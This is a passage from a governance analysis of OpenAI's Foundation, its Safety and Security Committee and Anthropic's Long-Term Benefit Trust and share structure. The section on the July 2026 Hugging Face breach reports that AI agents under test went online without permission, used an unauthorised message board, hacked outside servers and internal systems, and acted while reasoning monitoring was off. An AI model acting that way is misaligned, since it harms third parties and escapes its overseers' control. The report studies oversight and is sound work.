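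Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen, whom Mowshowitz quotes, overstated the case when he called the nonprofit's control "illusory" because he saw no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. In November 2023 the nonprofit's board dismissed Altman, although most of the directors who had removed him soon left, as Stokel-Walker (2026) recalled in *As Anthropic Goes Public*. Kolter also testified in May 2026 that the safety committee had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed. But there is no public example of the Foundation removing a company director since the restructuring.

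OpenAI defends the overlap as a way to "avoid fragmented governance" and keep the mission and commercial success advancing together. The argument has some force, because a board of outsiders would depend on the company's managers for information and might learn of a dangerous project only after the main decisions were over. Shared directors hear about the project as it develops, and their presence on both boards reduces the risk of conflicting demands from the company's board and the Foundation. But Foundation directors do not need votes on the company's board to stay informed. Kolter has the right to attend all meetings of the company's board and its committees and to receive the same papers as its directors, and OpenAI could give other Foundation directors the same access.

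To manage the overlap, paragraph 21 of the memorandum requires directors who serve on both boards to take a yearly course on their duties in each role, taught by the company's chief compliance officer and outside lawyers. The course can teach them to ask which board they are acting for, record the two sets of reasons separately and step aside when they have a personal interest. This would be useful if, for instance, the company wanted to sell a research division. As company directors, the nine may count a high price as a benefit to stockholders, but when the same sale comes before them for the Foundation's approval, they must ask whether it advances the mission.

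The training cannot give the directors a fresh perspective, and one of the trainers works for the company that the Foundation supervises. The paragraph is also a little confusing about what the directors should learn. It says the training should ensure "their duties are to the mission, not to private or other interests", but on matters other than safety and security, the company's directors must also weigh stockholders' interests. Not For Private Gain asked OpenAI to explain how directors handle the two roles in practice and whether the Foundation's board has its own lawyer.

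The Foundation's directors would also be more likely to form an independent view if they had staff to investigate the company. As of September 2026 the Foundation had no chief executive, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that any of its employees worked on overseeing the company. Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified in the trial of Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI that the nonprofit was a "grantmaking organization" and that the company was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety". His testimony suggests that he thinks of the Foundation mainly as a charity that gives money away, but he was answering a question about research staff, so it is weak evidence of how the board sees its legal duties.

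### Directors' business ties

Paragraph 15 of the memorandum requires a majority of the company's directors to be independent. Independent directors may not be employees or managers, and they must have no relationship or interest that could compromise their judgment. The company's board itself decides whether a director has such a relationship or interest.

On a narrow reading, eight of the nine directors are independent, since only Altman fails the first test. *Not For Private Gain* questions that reading because six of the nine have commercial ties to OpenAI or its market.

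| Director | Tie |
|---|---|
| Sam Altman | Investments in OpenAI's partners and suppliers |
| Bret Taylor | Chief executive of Sierra, which builds chatbots with OpenAI's models |
| Adam D'Angelo | Chief executive of Quora, whose Poe service is a major OpenAI customer |
| Adebayo Ogunlesi | His firm, Global Infrastructure Partners, is a partner in a $30 billion fund for AI data centres |
| David Vélez | Chief executive of Nubank, an OpenAI customer |
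| Robin Vince | Chief executive of BNY, an OpenAI customer |

If all these ties disqualified a director, only Sue Desmond-Hellmann, Paul Nakasone and Nicole Seligman would count as independent, and OpenAI would be in breach of paragraph 15. That standard would be harsh, since BNY is a large bank that buys software from many companies, and Vince, its chief executive, has little reason to risk his reputation over one supplier. Taylor's company, Sierra, depends much more on OpenAI because its products use OpenAI's models. Taylor could gain from an early release of a better model or lose from a long delay, so his role as chair of both boards deserves more scrutiny than Vince's seat.

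Altman's interests are the largest. He has no direct equity in OpenAI, but he confirmed in court that he has an indirect interest through the startup investor Y Combinator, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. Musk's lawyers showed the court a list of Altman's stakes in nine companies that had done business with OpenAI. The stakes were worth more than $2 billion in total at the end of 2025, according to Reuters' *OpenAI chief Altman has over $2 billion stake in companies* (2026). They included $1.7 billion in Helion Energy, which is trying to build a fusion power plant, $633 million in the payments company Stripe and $258 million in Retro Biosciences, which develops anti-ageing drugs.

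The most troubling case is Helion, an energy company in which Altman had a large personal investment. Altman testified that he asked OpenAI's board in late 2022 to explore working with Helion and vouched for the deal. In 2024 Helion, which has no revenue, agreed to supply OpenAI with energy in the future. Altman testified that he had recused himself at both companies and that his signature was not on the deal. He left Helion's board in March 2026 as the two companies discussed a larger deal. Recusal kept him out of the final decision, but he had already recommended Helion to OpenAI's board, and the other directors knew about his investment.

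Musk's lawyer also saw an "obvious conflict" in a 2024 content deal with Reddit, because Altman held a large stake in Reddit and had led the negotiations. Altman replied that the board was to approve the final terms and that other people had been in the room with him. He called this "a well-discussed standard corporate recusal."

The chip maker Cerebras is a weaker example, at least against Altman. The *OpenAI Report Card* highlighted a $20 billion contract that OpenAI signed with Cerebras about two months after the restructuring, while Altman, D'Angelo and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, owned shares in it. Reuters reported a computing deal with Cerebras worth $10 billion. Either figure is large, but Altman's stake was worth only $3.2 million, a tiny part of his investments.

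These stakes mainly give Altman a reason to favour certain suppliers, which is a different problem from releasing unsafe models. The two problems can overlap because faster growth at OpenAI increases its demand for power and chips. In May 2026, ten Republican state attorneys general asked the SEC to examine the matter before OpenAI lists its shares. A committee of the House of Representatives also asked Altman how OpenAI prevents conflicts of interest.

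Paragraph 16 of the memorandum should help with such cases. It requires conflict-of-interest policies and three company committees made up only of independent directors, one each for audit and risk, pay, and nominations and governance. As of September 2026, OpenAI had not published the details of its conflict policy or confirmed who sits on the committees, so outsiders could not tell whether directors with business ties were reviewing one another's deals.

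### The Foundation's financial interest

Even a director with no business ties would have to consider the Foundation's own wealth. The Foundation began 2025 with about $14 million and ended the year with about $167 billion, made up of OpenAI equity worth about $140.2 billion and rights to further shares worth about $26.8 billion. According to Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026), the New York Times found these figures in a new tax filing and reported that they made the Foundation the largest US charity by estimated assets.

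Nearly all of the OpenAI Foundation's wealth depends on OpenAI's value. If OpenAI shelved an important model and its share value fell by 10 per cent, the Foundation's equity would shrink by about $14 billion, around 340 times the $41 million it gave away in 2025.

However, the Foundation could lose $14 billion on paper without cancelling a single grant. It announced in March 2026 that it would spend at least $1 billion over the following year, which is less than 1 per cent of its assets. Directors who defended a risky release by pointing to the Foundation's charitable work would therefore have a weak argument, at least until the Foundation spends far more.

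OpenAI presents the Foundation's stake in the company as an advantage because it ties the charity's resources to the value the company creates over the long term. The Foundation has promised $25 billion to cure diseases and make society more resilient to AI, which a nonprofit with $14 million could not have promised. A long-term owner also has reason to fear a disaster that would ruin the company, though most of the damage could fall on others.

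Mowshowitz estimated that the restructuring cost the nonprofit more than $250 billion, because the nonprofit gave up its right to all profits above the caps on investors' returns in exchange for a 26 per cent stake. His estimate depends on OpenAI becoming extraordinarily profitable. The old right also tied the nonprofit's wealth to OpenAI's success, so the conflict between money and caution existed before the restructuring.

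The Foundation could reduce that conflict by gradually selling its shares and investing the money elsewhere. A costly safety decision would then shrink its endowment less, but each sale would leave it with fewer votes to protect a cautious director from removal.

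## How Anthropic divides control between a trust, founders and shareholders

The OpenAI Foundation chooses OpenAI PBC's directors and also owns a very valuable stake in the company. By contrast, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) elects most of the company's board but has no share in its profits, so the trust would not lose money if a safety delay reduced them. However, the trust does not control Anthropic alone. Since the company's listing in November 2026, seven of its founders have controlled the vote for the remaining directors, and the trust needs other people's cooperation to fill one of its own seats.

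### The trust as Anthropic designed it in 2023

When Anthropic explained the trust in 2023, it pointed out that only stockholders can elect, remove or sue a company's directors. Even in a public benefit corporation, the public cannot remove a director who ignores its interests, so Anthropic wanted to create a kind of stockholder who could.

Anthropic thought that AI's effects on people outside the company might be larger than those of any earlier industry. It intended the trust for extreme events, such as a race to market in which a company might neglect to test its models for catastrophic risks. It did not expect the trust to intervene in everyday business, where it saw little conflict between profit and public benefit.

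*Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, by Morley, Berger and Simmerman, lawyers who helped draft the arrangement, describes its legal form. The trust is a "purpose trust" under Delaware law, so its trustees serve a stated purpose rather than particular beneficiaries. They must use their powers to ensure that Anthropic combines its pursuit of profit with its mission and with the interests of the people it affects. In an ordinary trust, the beneficiaries can go to court if the trustees neglect them. Here, the trust agreement gives the power to enforce the trustees' duty to the company and to groups of stockholders who have owned enough stock for long enough.

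Anthropic's board picked the first five trustees after a year-long search. Since then, the trustees have chosen their own successors. Zinner (2026), in *Anthropic After the IPO*, reports that they choose them by majority vote and serve one-year terms, which they can renew without limit. The trustees must consult Anthropic's directors and chief executive about new trustees but do not need their consent.

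The trust's Class T shares at first entitled it to elect one of Anthropic's five directors. That number was to rise to two and then three as time passed or the company raised more money, and Anthropic promised the trust a majority within four years. Anthropic said it was moving slowly because the trust was an experiment and it wanted time to correct mistakes, and because it thought a young company works best when few people have to agree. The board has since grown to seven seats. According to Zinner, the trust has had the right to elect four of them since February 2026.

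Trustees can also ask Anthropic for any information or resources they reasonably need. The company may refuse in some cases, for example if it needs to protect customers' confidential information or if the request would take far more effort than it is worth to the trust.

### Five classes of stock

Anthropic now has five classes of common stock, according to its *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). The "general vote" in the table covers matters put to stockholders generally, including the election of any director the trust does not choose.

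| Class | Holders | Claim on profits | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders and other stockholders | Yes | 49.9 per cent of the general vote, shared among them |
| F | A company that seven founders own, the Founder LLC (one share) | No | 50.1 per cent of the general vote |
| T | The LTBT (one share) | No | Elects and removes a majority of the directors |
| N | Mainly business partners, such as Amazon and Google | Yes, the same as Class A | None, unless the law requires one |
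| E | Employees other than the co-founders | No | A few limited matters |

Holders of Anthropic's Class N shares, who include some of its richest investors, have no general vote. Zinner puts Amazon's stake at 14.6 per cent of the company and Google's at 13.4 per cent, so together they own more than a quarter of Anthropic without an ordinary vote. If they sell their shares to an unaffiliated buyer, the shares generally convert to Class A and gain votes. Those votes are part of the same 49.9 per cent, so the sale doesn't reduce the founders' share of the vote. Class N holders can still have a legal right to vote in special cases, such as on a charter amendment that would worsen the class's own rights.

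Anthropic has also put 846.8 million Class N shares, worth about $70 billion at the listing price of $83 a share, into a charitable vehicle called the Public Benefit Fund. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, puts this at about 5 per cent of the company, while Vonk (2026), in *Anthropic goes public*, gives 6.5 per cent. The two figures probably use different share counts, since companies often report one total for issued stock and a larger one that includes stock they have promised.

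The fund would lose money if Anthropic shelved an important model, just as the OpenAI Foundation would if OpenAI shelved one. But the fund holds non-voting shares, so it cannot vote against directors who choose caution.

### Why public stockholders cannot win a contested vote

If a group of pension funds nominated its own candidate for one of the three seats the trust does not fill, that candidate would get only 49.9 per cent of the vote even if every Class A shareholder voted for them. The Founder LLC's single Class F share carries the other 50.1 per cent, so the LLC could elect someone else.

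In practice, opponents would do worse, because the founders also own Class A shares. Lichtenberg reports that each of the seven founders has about 240 million, or nearly 1.7 billion in total. Anthropic reported that the whole public offering came to 1.127 billion shares. Selling more Class A stock later would not help the public either, because this would only divide the 49.9 per cent among more people.

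The general vote fills three board seats, held by Dario Amodei, the chief executive; his sister Daniela Amodei, the president and board chair; and Yasmin Razavi, a partner at the venture capital firm Spark Capital. Holders of preferred stock chose Razavi before the listing, but the founders can now decide whether she stays.

A majority of the Founder LLC's seven members decides how it votes. The members are the two Amodeis, Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Christopher Olah. Wise (2026) points out in *Anthropic IPO Live* that any four of them can therefore decide every general vote, and that Benjamin Mann, often called a co-founder, is not a member.

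If the founders cannot reach a majority, their Class F votes split in the same proportions as the Class A votes, so ordinary stockholders decide the outcome. For example, if Class A holders support a proposal by 60 to 40, the Class F votes also split 60 to 40 and the proposal passes. Such deadlocks should be rare while the founders' group has seven members, because a yes-or-no vote can only tie if somebody abstains.

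The founders lose their share of the vote if the LLC has had fewer than three of them as members for 90 days. They can keep it while holding very little of the company, since according to Lichtenberg a founder can give away 98 per cent of his or her shares and still have a say. Three founders who did so would together own about 14 million shares, or roughly 0.1 per cent of Anthropic, and would still control 50.1 per cent of the general vote. Any two of the three could decide how to cast that vote.

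After the share lapses, Class A holders will have the whole general vote, but they will not be able to replace the board quickly. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report, explains that the directors will divide into three groups of similar size and serve three-year terms, with one group standing for election at a time. Companies once commonly used such staggered terms to slow hostile takeovers. The trust will also still elect a majority of the board, which is why Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic once enough founders have left.

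### What the founders' share is for

Anthropic justifies giving the founders this power by calling them "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission" in its filing, which Ya Libnan's *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* (2026) quotes. In their letter to investors, according to Vonk, the founders say they want to remain free to move more slowly than they could if safety requires it, even if they lose ground to competitors. As an example, they cite a model they at first held back from wide release because its hacking abilities were too advanced.

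A takeover offer would be the hardest test of that freedom. In *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (Ortutay, 2026), Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at the University of California, Berkeley, argued that Twitter's directors had a duty to stockholders to accept Elon Musk's offer because it was so far above the company's estimated value. That duty would have held even if they had thought Musk the wrong person to run a public forum. Anthropic's directors are allowed to weigh the public benefit against the price, and the founders' votes make it hard for disappointed stockholders to punish them for refusing an offer.

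All of this protects the founders from investors but does not ensure that the founders will be careful. Class F carries no duty to vote for safety, and each founder's ordinary shares were worth about $20 billion at the listing price. The founders have each pledged to give away 80 per cent of their Anthropic stock, but a founder who kept the rest would still have about $4 billion tied to the share price. Two of them also run the company. If they misjudge a risk, ordinary stockholders cannot correct them, so the trust is the main check inside the company.

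### The trust's fourth seat

The trust elects four directors and the general vote elects three, so the trust has a majority of one. 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), a Chinese summary of a TechCrunch report, explains that one of the trust's four seats is held by a "designated" director. When the trust chooses this director, or removes them without alleging misconduct, the board's nominating committee can refuse to approve the decision and leave it to a vote of Anthropic's employees.

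This seems to be an important use of the employees' Class E stock. Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) had already relayed a report that employees would get tie-breaking votes on some corporate issues. The co-founders have no Class E shares, so they cannot vote with the employees.

The condition covers only one seat, but that seat determines who has the majority, because the trust can freely choose three other directors and the founders also have three.

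Daniela Amodei, one of Anthropic's founders, sits on the nominating committee, which can challenge the trust. Nasdaq, where Anthropic's shares trade, normally expects such a committee to be independent of management, but it exempts "controlled companies". KSL reports that Anthropic counts as one because of the trust's power over the board. The trust's majority therefore allows Amodei to serve on the committee.

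For much of 2026 the trust had no majority in practice. Jay Kreps, one of its directors, resigned in May, and his seat was still empty in late October. That left the trust with three of the six sitting directors: Reed Hastings, the co-founder of Netflix; Chris Liddell, a former chief financial officer of Microsoft; and Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis. Under the charter in force before the listing, loops found, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, could normally break a tied board vote. If the three trust directors had opposed a release and the other three had supported it, he could have decided the matter. The trust could have prevented this by filling the empty seat.

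### Who can overrule the trust

Under the 2023 design, the trustees could change the trust's powers by agreement with the stockholders or, until the trust gained the right to elect a majority of the board, with the directors. A large enough supermajority of stockholders could also change them without the trustees' consent. Morley and his co-authors described this provision as a safeguard for stockholders against the trustees. Anthropic called it a "failsafe" and set the required supermajority to rise as the trust gained power, reasoning that the company would have less need to experiment and more at stake.

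Critics in online AI safety forums argued in 2023 and 2024 that the failsafe might make the trust powerless. At first they did not know how large the supermajority had to be. They later found the thresholds in Anthropic's charter but still could not tell how much stock each investor owned. If a few investors held most of it, the trust could act only as long as they allowed it.

By September 2026 the charter no longer directly supported this criticism. It contained no provision for other stockholders to override the trust, according to loops. It allowed the trust's share to become ordinary stock only with the trust's consent and supermajorities of several classes. loops inferred that any remaining failsafe must be in the trust agreement, which Anthropic had not published by early October. The charter also implied that the trust had signed a voting agreement with other stockholders. That agreement,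 also unpublished, might restrict whom the trust can appoint.

The listing has changed who could use a failsafe, if one survives. If the trust agreement counts the same votes as a general stockholder vote and requires 75 per cent, no group of investors could reach the threshold against the founders' wishes, because everyone except the Founder LLC has at most 49.9 per cent. The founders could not reach it alone and would need another 24.9 points, or about half of all the Class A votes, though they could count their own Class A shares towards that. Amazon and Google could not help either side with their Class N stock.

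Mowshowitz reads the October 2026 filing as letting the founders and employees together overrule the trust, which is a different danger from the one earlier critics raised. The procedure for the designated director fits his description. A founder on the nominating committee could persuade its other members to reject the trust's candidate, and the employees could then side with the committee. But this is narrower than a general power to overrule the trust, because it does not let anyone dismiss a trustee or fill the trust's three other seats.

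The employees' power could be wider than that. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) describes Class E as voting on "specified protections". If these include the trust's own rights, the founders and employees might be able to change the rules as well as block a director. On the evidence so far, public stockholders cannot overrule the trust alone, but the founders may be able to if enough employees or other Class A holders support them.

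Anthropic has also planned for Class T stock disappearing or ending up with someone who does not share the mission. KSL reports that the directors would still have to follow the public benefit provisions. This is a weak substitute, because the balancing duty leaves directors so much discretion. The experts who spoke to Ortutay similarly complained that the structure as a whole gave Anthropic wide leeway to decide how to measure its benefit to society.

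### What the trust could do about one unsafe release

The trust cannot veto a release. According to Popular AI, Anthropic's filing expressly denies the trustees any authority to run day-to-day management or set strategy. They can give advice and choose directors.

Anthropic must also tell the trust in advance about certain major actions. In the September 2026 charter, loops found that these included transferring either a sufficiently capable model or a majority of the company's shares. Notice gives the trustees time to act through their directors, but Anthropic does not need their permission. Selling access to a new version of Claude probably does not count as a transfer, since the model stays on computers that Anthropic uses and controls.

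Suppose Anthropic's managers plan to release a model next week, but the trustees have asked for the test results and believe the model could help someone build a biological weapon. The trustees would first warn the board, which oversees the managers and can order them to wait. That order takes four votes if all seven directors are present, so the four directors whom the trust elected can stop the release if they agree with the trustees.

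If those four directors disagree with the trustees, the trust can replace three of them freely. If the founders' three directors support the release, the designated director then has the deciding vote. If that director supports it too, the board approves the release by four votes to three over the trustees' objection. The trustees could try to remove the designated director as well, but the nominating committee could refer the removal to the employees. Alleging misconduct would avoid that step, but an honest disagreement about risk would be hard to call misconduct. The trust would also have to get its replacement past the same committee.

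This could easily take longer than a week. The new directors could later withdraw the model, but someone might already have used it to do harm.

The trust is better suited to dealing with a board that neglects safety year after year. It can decline to re-elect such directors and look for more careful ones, and directors who know this may behave differently even if none are replaced. Anthropic had this kind of influence in mind in 2023, when it wrote that the trust would deal mainly with long-range issues. But the directors the trust elects owe the same duties as the rest of the board and are not its delegates. They may also come to see matters as the managers do, since the managers supply most of their information.

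Stokel-Walker asked who at Anthropic can say no when commercial and safety interests conflict. The managers and the board can block a particular release, but the trustees can only choose some of the board members.

### A safety body or a governance body

Mowshowitz thinks the LTBT looks like a good governance body but not like an AI safety body, and its membership supports his view. The first five trustees included the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, who joined the OpenAI Foundation's board in September 2026. The others were Jason Matheny of the research organisation RAND, Kanika Bahl of the charity Evidence Action, Zach Robinson of the charitable group Effective Ventures US, and Neil "Buddy" Shah of the Clinton Health Access Initiative.

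Only Shah, who chairs the trust, remains. The other current trustees are Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the US Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist who also advises the US government on national security. Bernanke joined in June 2026 and Stubbs in October. The fifth seat was vacant when Anthropic filed its final prospectus in November. None of the four made a career in AI safety research, although Anthropic's filing lists AI safety first among the kinds of expertise the company expects trustees to have.

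But the trustees' main job is to judge directors, and they may not need to understand every safety test to do that. Bernanke ran a public institution through a financial crisis. A physicist can ask Anthropic's researchers hard questions about their evidence. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*, expected the listing to put growing pressure on Anthropic's governance. People with reputations and careers elsewhere may resist that pressure more easily than researchers who hope to work in the industry again.

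The trust's legal purpose also favours expertise in general governance. The trustees must make sure that Anthropic balances its stockholders' financial interests with the public's, so a trustee who always put safety first would depart from that purpose. The trustees can still elect a director who knows the technical risks well. In October, the board's safety and risk committee consisted of Narasimhan and Liddell, both of whom the trust had elected. Narasimhan has useful experience running a company that must prove its products safe before selling them, but neither man is an AI researcher. The trustees could have added one when Kreps left the board in May, but more than five months later they had not filled the seat.

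## OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee and its power to stop a release

The Safety and Security Committee (SSC), a small committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, can order OpenAI PBC to add safeguards to a model or hold back its release. Anthropic's trustees can choose directors but cannot stop a release themselves. SSC members may consider only the mission when they decide. But the committee learns about risks mainly from the company's managers, and in the summer of 2026 some early warnings about a dangerous test did not even reach the managers who needed them.

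### From advisory panel to veto

OpenAI's board created the committee on 28 May 2024. Jan Leike, who had co-led a team working on how to control very capable AI, had just resigned and accused the company of neglecting "safety culture and processes" in favour of "shiny products". OpenAI (2024) named Bret Taylor as the committee's chair, alongside three other directors, Sam Altman, Adam D'Angelo and Nicole Seligman, and five senior employees, including the chief scientist and the head of security. Six of the nine original members, including Altman, therefore worked for OpenAI. The committee could only make recommendations to the full board. Fortune (2024) said Altman's role was likely to attract scrutiny after Leike's criticisms.

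OpenAI rebuilt the committee that September, after a 90-day review. Zico Kolter became chair of a group of four that no longer included Altman or any employees. The other members were D'Angelo, Seligman and Paul Nakasone, a retired US Army general. According to OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024), the committee would, "along with the full board", have authority to delay a release until the company had dealt with safety concerns. That wording left it unclear whether the committee could act alone. In an update on its voluntary commitments, OpenAI (2025) described this power as the committee's own and did not mention the full board.

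Kolter told Fortune (2025) that the restructuring agreements of October 2025 largely confirmed the authority his committee already had. The attorneys general thus made an existing veto harder for OpenAI to take away.

Paul Christiano joined the committee in September 2026, bringing it to five members if nobody had left. D'Angelo, Seligman and Nakasone also sit on the company's board, so directors with seats on both boards still have a majority. Before Christiano joined, the committee consisted of those three and Kolter.

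### What the committee can order

Paragraph 9 of the California Attorney General's memorandum makes the Safety and Security Committee a committee of the Foundation rather than of the company. The committee oversees the company's safety and security practices in developing and deploying models. The paragraph also requires a contract between the Foundation and the company that gives the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's actions in this area. Under paragraph 11, the committee can require safeguards and can halt a release even if the company's own risk thresholds would allow it.

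An approval right is stronger than a power to halt, because the company has to wait for the committee's decision. If the committee can only halt releases, a model goes out unless the members learn of a danger and act in time. The word "effective" makes it hard to tell which power OpenAI agreed to. It may mean that the company doesn't need formal approval as long as the committee can always block a release. Under the memorandum, the right should match "current practice prior to the Recapitalization", but OpenAI has not published a full account of that practice. As of September 2026, it also had not published the contract or the resolution of 15 September 2024 in which the nonprofit's board set out the committee's authority.

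The company cannot answer an objection by saying that the model passed its tests, because of the clause about thresholds. This matters most when a danger is new. OpenAI determined in August 2026 that its Astra models might have "critical" hacking abilities, but Not For Private Gain found that the company's safety framework did not yet set out safeguards for models at that level. The committee would have had to judge for itself what was safe enough. It may also share the blame for the gap, since OpenAI said in 2024 that the committee would approve the framework for model launches.

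If the company released a model against the committee's orders, the Foundation could presumably sue for breach of contract or dismiss the company's directors. Either step would probably need a decision by the Foundation's board, where nine of the eleven members are also company directors. That board could also try to narrow the committee's authority, but it would have to notify California's attorney general before any material change, and abolishing the power to halt releases would violate the memorandum. Replacing the committee's members would be easier, because the memorandum's only lasting condition on membership is that the chair must be a Foundation director without a seat on the company's board.

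Paragraph 10 gives Kolter the right to attend the company's board meetings and to read its directors' papers and anything else the board receives about the safety and security of AI. It does not entitle him to see a warning that managers don't show the board. Paragraph 13 obliges the company to give the Foundation reasonable access to its research and employees, so he could ask for more, but he would need to know what to ask for.

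### How a release passes through the committee

OpenAI has described the review only in outline. Before a major release, the company's staff test the model and its leaders brief the committee on the results. The committee can ask for more data before its final review, and it can then approve the release, demand changes or stop it. For o1, a model from 2024, the committee reviewed the test results and the criteria OpenAI used to decide whether the model was fit for launch. Reviewing the criteria is valuable because a model can pass a test that was too easy.

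| Stage | What is public | What is not public |
|---|---|---|
| Briefing | Company leaders present the safety evaluations for major releases. The committee also has regular contact with the safety and security teams. | Which releases count as major, how long before launch the briefing takes place, and whether members hear from staff who disagree with their managers |
| Questions | The committee can ask for more data, and has done so. | Whether it can commission tests of its own |
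| Decision | It can require safeguards, delay a release or halt it. | How many votes it needs and whether it records its reasons |
| After release | It receives reports on how the company monitors its models in use. | Whether it can order the company to withdraw a model |

The timing of the briefing could matter as much as the committee's formal powers. A committee that sees test results two months before a launch can ask for another test with little disruption. Two days before the launch, the same request means postponing an announcement that customers and investors may already expect, so members will feel more pressure not to make it.

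The limit to "major" releases is also a potential weakness, because several modest updates could together make a model much more capable without any one of them reaching the committee. OpenAI uses some models only internally, and a review that begins with a planned release might never cover them.

### Two formal delays

The best evidence that the committee uses its power is Kolter's testimony on 12 May 2026, in the trial of Musk's lawsuit. He said the committee had twice "sort of formally requested a delay of models", and that many other times it had asked for information or data before its final review, which also delayed the model. He said nobody had pushed back when the committee used its authority.

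Two formal requests in the 20 months since the committee became independent are enough to show that it does more than approve whatever it receives. The informal delays may be even better evidence, because a committee that approved everything automatically would have little reason to keep asking for data.

But Kolter's account does not show how demanding the committee is. Neither he nor OpenAI has publicly identified the models, the risks or the length of the delays, which could have been a week to repeat a test or three months to fix a dangerous flaw. The lack of pushback could mean that managers respect the committee, or that it has never asked for anything they strongly opposed. Kolter also said the committee "requested" delays, although the memorandum lets it "require" them. He may have been polite, since OpenAI has good reason to accept requests from a committee that can give it orders.

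Kolter testified four months before OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, so his two delays do not include that one.

### Who knew what before the Hugging Face breach

The committee faced a different kind of problem in July 2026, when models broke into Hugging Face while OpenAI was testing their hacking abilities. The models were working as agents, carrying out tasks over many steps on their own. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the agents ran their own code on 41 of the platform's servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They also got into OpenAI's internal systems.

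OpenAI published its findings on 26 August. They show that different groups of employees had seen parts of the problem up to seven weeks before the break-in.

| Date in 2026 | Who knew | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using an unauthorised message board and agents going online without permission. | The leaders who handled a related incident in July did not know about the message board or understand its significance. |
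| 27 June | On-call staff traced a security alert to agents in a test. | They decided that the test did not have to stop. |
| 5 July | The security team opened an incident after agents crashed an internal service. | It made repairs, and the company resumed the tests on 7 July. |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announced that an AI agent had attacked it. | OpenAI did not yet know that its own models were responsible. |
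| 19–20 July | OpenAI's security team investigated a new alert. | It began stopping the tests and connected the activity to Hugging Face. |
| 21 July | OpenAI told the public. | It said it was regularly briefing the SSC on its new controls. |

OpenAI admitted in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that weaknesses in how it escalated early warnings had contributed to the incident. It wrote that some of those warnings "should have triggered an earlier response".

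The committee's role before 21 July is unknown. In September, Not For Private Gain still could not determine whether anyone had told the committee about the earlier failures. The committee could easily have known nothing about them, since the May observations had not reached the leaders in charge of the July response. If so, its members could not have ordered a halt, but they would still have to explain why a committee that oversees safety practices had no reliable way to learn of such failures.

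The power to stop a release would not have helped much either. According to OpenAI (2026), the model that did most of the damage was a research prototype that the company never meant to release. If the committee starts its review when the company plans a launch, it would never have reviewed this model. The memorandum also lets the committee oversee model development and require "mitigation measures" short of halting a release, so it could plausibly have ordered the company to suspend the tests or tighten the controls on them. OpenAI has not said whether the committee reviews dangerous internal tests in advance.

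A review of that kind might have caught OpenAI's decision not to run its system for monitoring models' written reasoning during these tests. The company later concluded that the version it was using by August would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. Directors do not need to understand the details of an attack to ask whether monitoring is on during tests of a model's hacking ability.

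More is known about what the committee did afterwards. On 23 July, Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, avoided journalists' questions about the incident. The next day, Fortune (2026) quoted a spokesperson as saying that the company was conducting a thorough review with outside advisers and "with oversight from our Safety and Security Committee". OpenAI also promised to go over the completed review with the committee and the internal Safety Advisory Group. It later paused some training, tightened its security and moved staff to safety work. In its August account, OpenAI presented these as the company's own measures and did not say whether the committee had ordered any of them.

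A full review would have to ask what the committee itself knew and whether it should have known more, yet the committee was overseeing the review. Outside investigators did not provide that full review. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, two independent AI safety organisations, to examine only the events between 7 and 13 July. That period includes the attack on Hugging Face but not the observations in May or the decision on 27 June to let the test continue. Their report mainly concerned how the agents behaved. Several public officials have since opened investigations, and they may get further because they can demand internal documents.

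### Whether part-time directors can supervise OpenAI

Not For Private Gain worried about the committee's capacity from the start, arguing in November 2025 that part-time directors could not realistically oversee a company with thousands of employees on their own. It wanted the committee to have full-time staff and expert consultants so that it would not become a rubber stamp. Ten months later, it still saw no sign of such staff. Kolter had confirmed at the trial that the Foundation had made its first full-time hires only a few months before, and the hires the Foundation had announced were for grantmaking and general operations.

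The critics have a good case, but part-time directors can supervise large and dangerous businesses if they have the right support. Bank directors are mostly part-time too, but a bank normally has an internal audit department that reports directly to a committee of the board and can examine any part of the business. The SSC has no publicly known equivalent. It hears from OpenAI's safety teams, but those teams work for the managers whose decisions the committee reviews.

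More staff would not have been enough to prevent the Hugging Face incident. Two analysts working for the committee in June 2026 would probably have missed the same warnings if they had seen only the papers managers prepared for it. They would have needed direct access to security alerts and the right to question the employees who handled them. With that access, even a very small team might have asked why agents that were supposed to be offline kept reaching the internet.

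Paragraph 13 of the memorandum requires the company to provide, free of charge, the employees and resources that the Foundation reasonably needs for its mission. If the two sides disagree, the Foundation's board decides. So if the committee is short of staff, the Foundation's directors are at least as responsible as the company. But employees on loan from the company would still depend on it for their careers, and the Foundation is rich enough to hire its own.

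Paragraph 13 of the memorandum does not mention the committee and sets no minimum, so the *OpenAI Report Card* goes too far when it claims that the memorandum requires the Foundation to staff the committee properly. This would also make a breach difficult to prove. Not For Private Gain called OpenAI only "potentially noncompliant" on this point, partly because the contract with the details is not public.

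Taylor added to the critics' doubts by testifying that the company is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety." Not For Private Gain objected that this ignored the Foundation's commitments. Taylor was right about who does the daily work, but his answer was incomplete about who is responsible, since the restructuring agreements let the Foundation's committee overrule the company on safety. He surely knew this, having chaired the committee in 2024. Kolter's testimony is better evidence of how the committee works in practice, because he described occasions when it had intervened.

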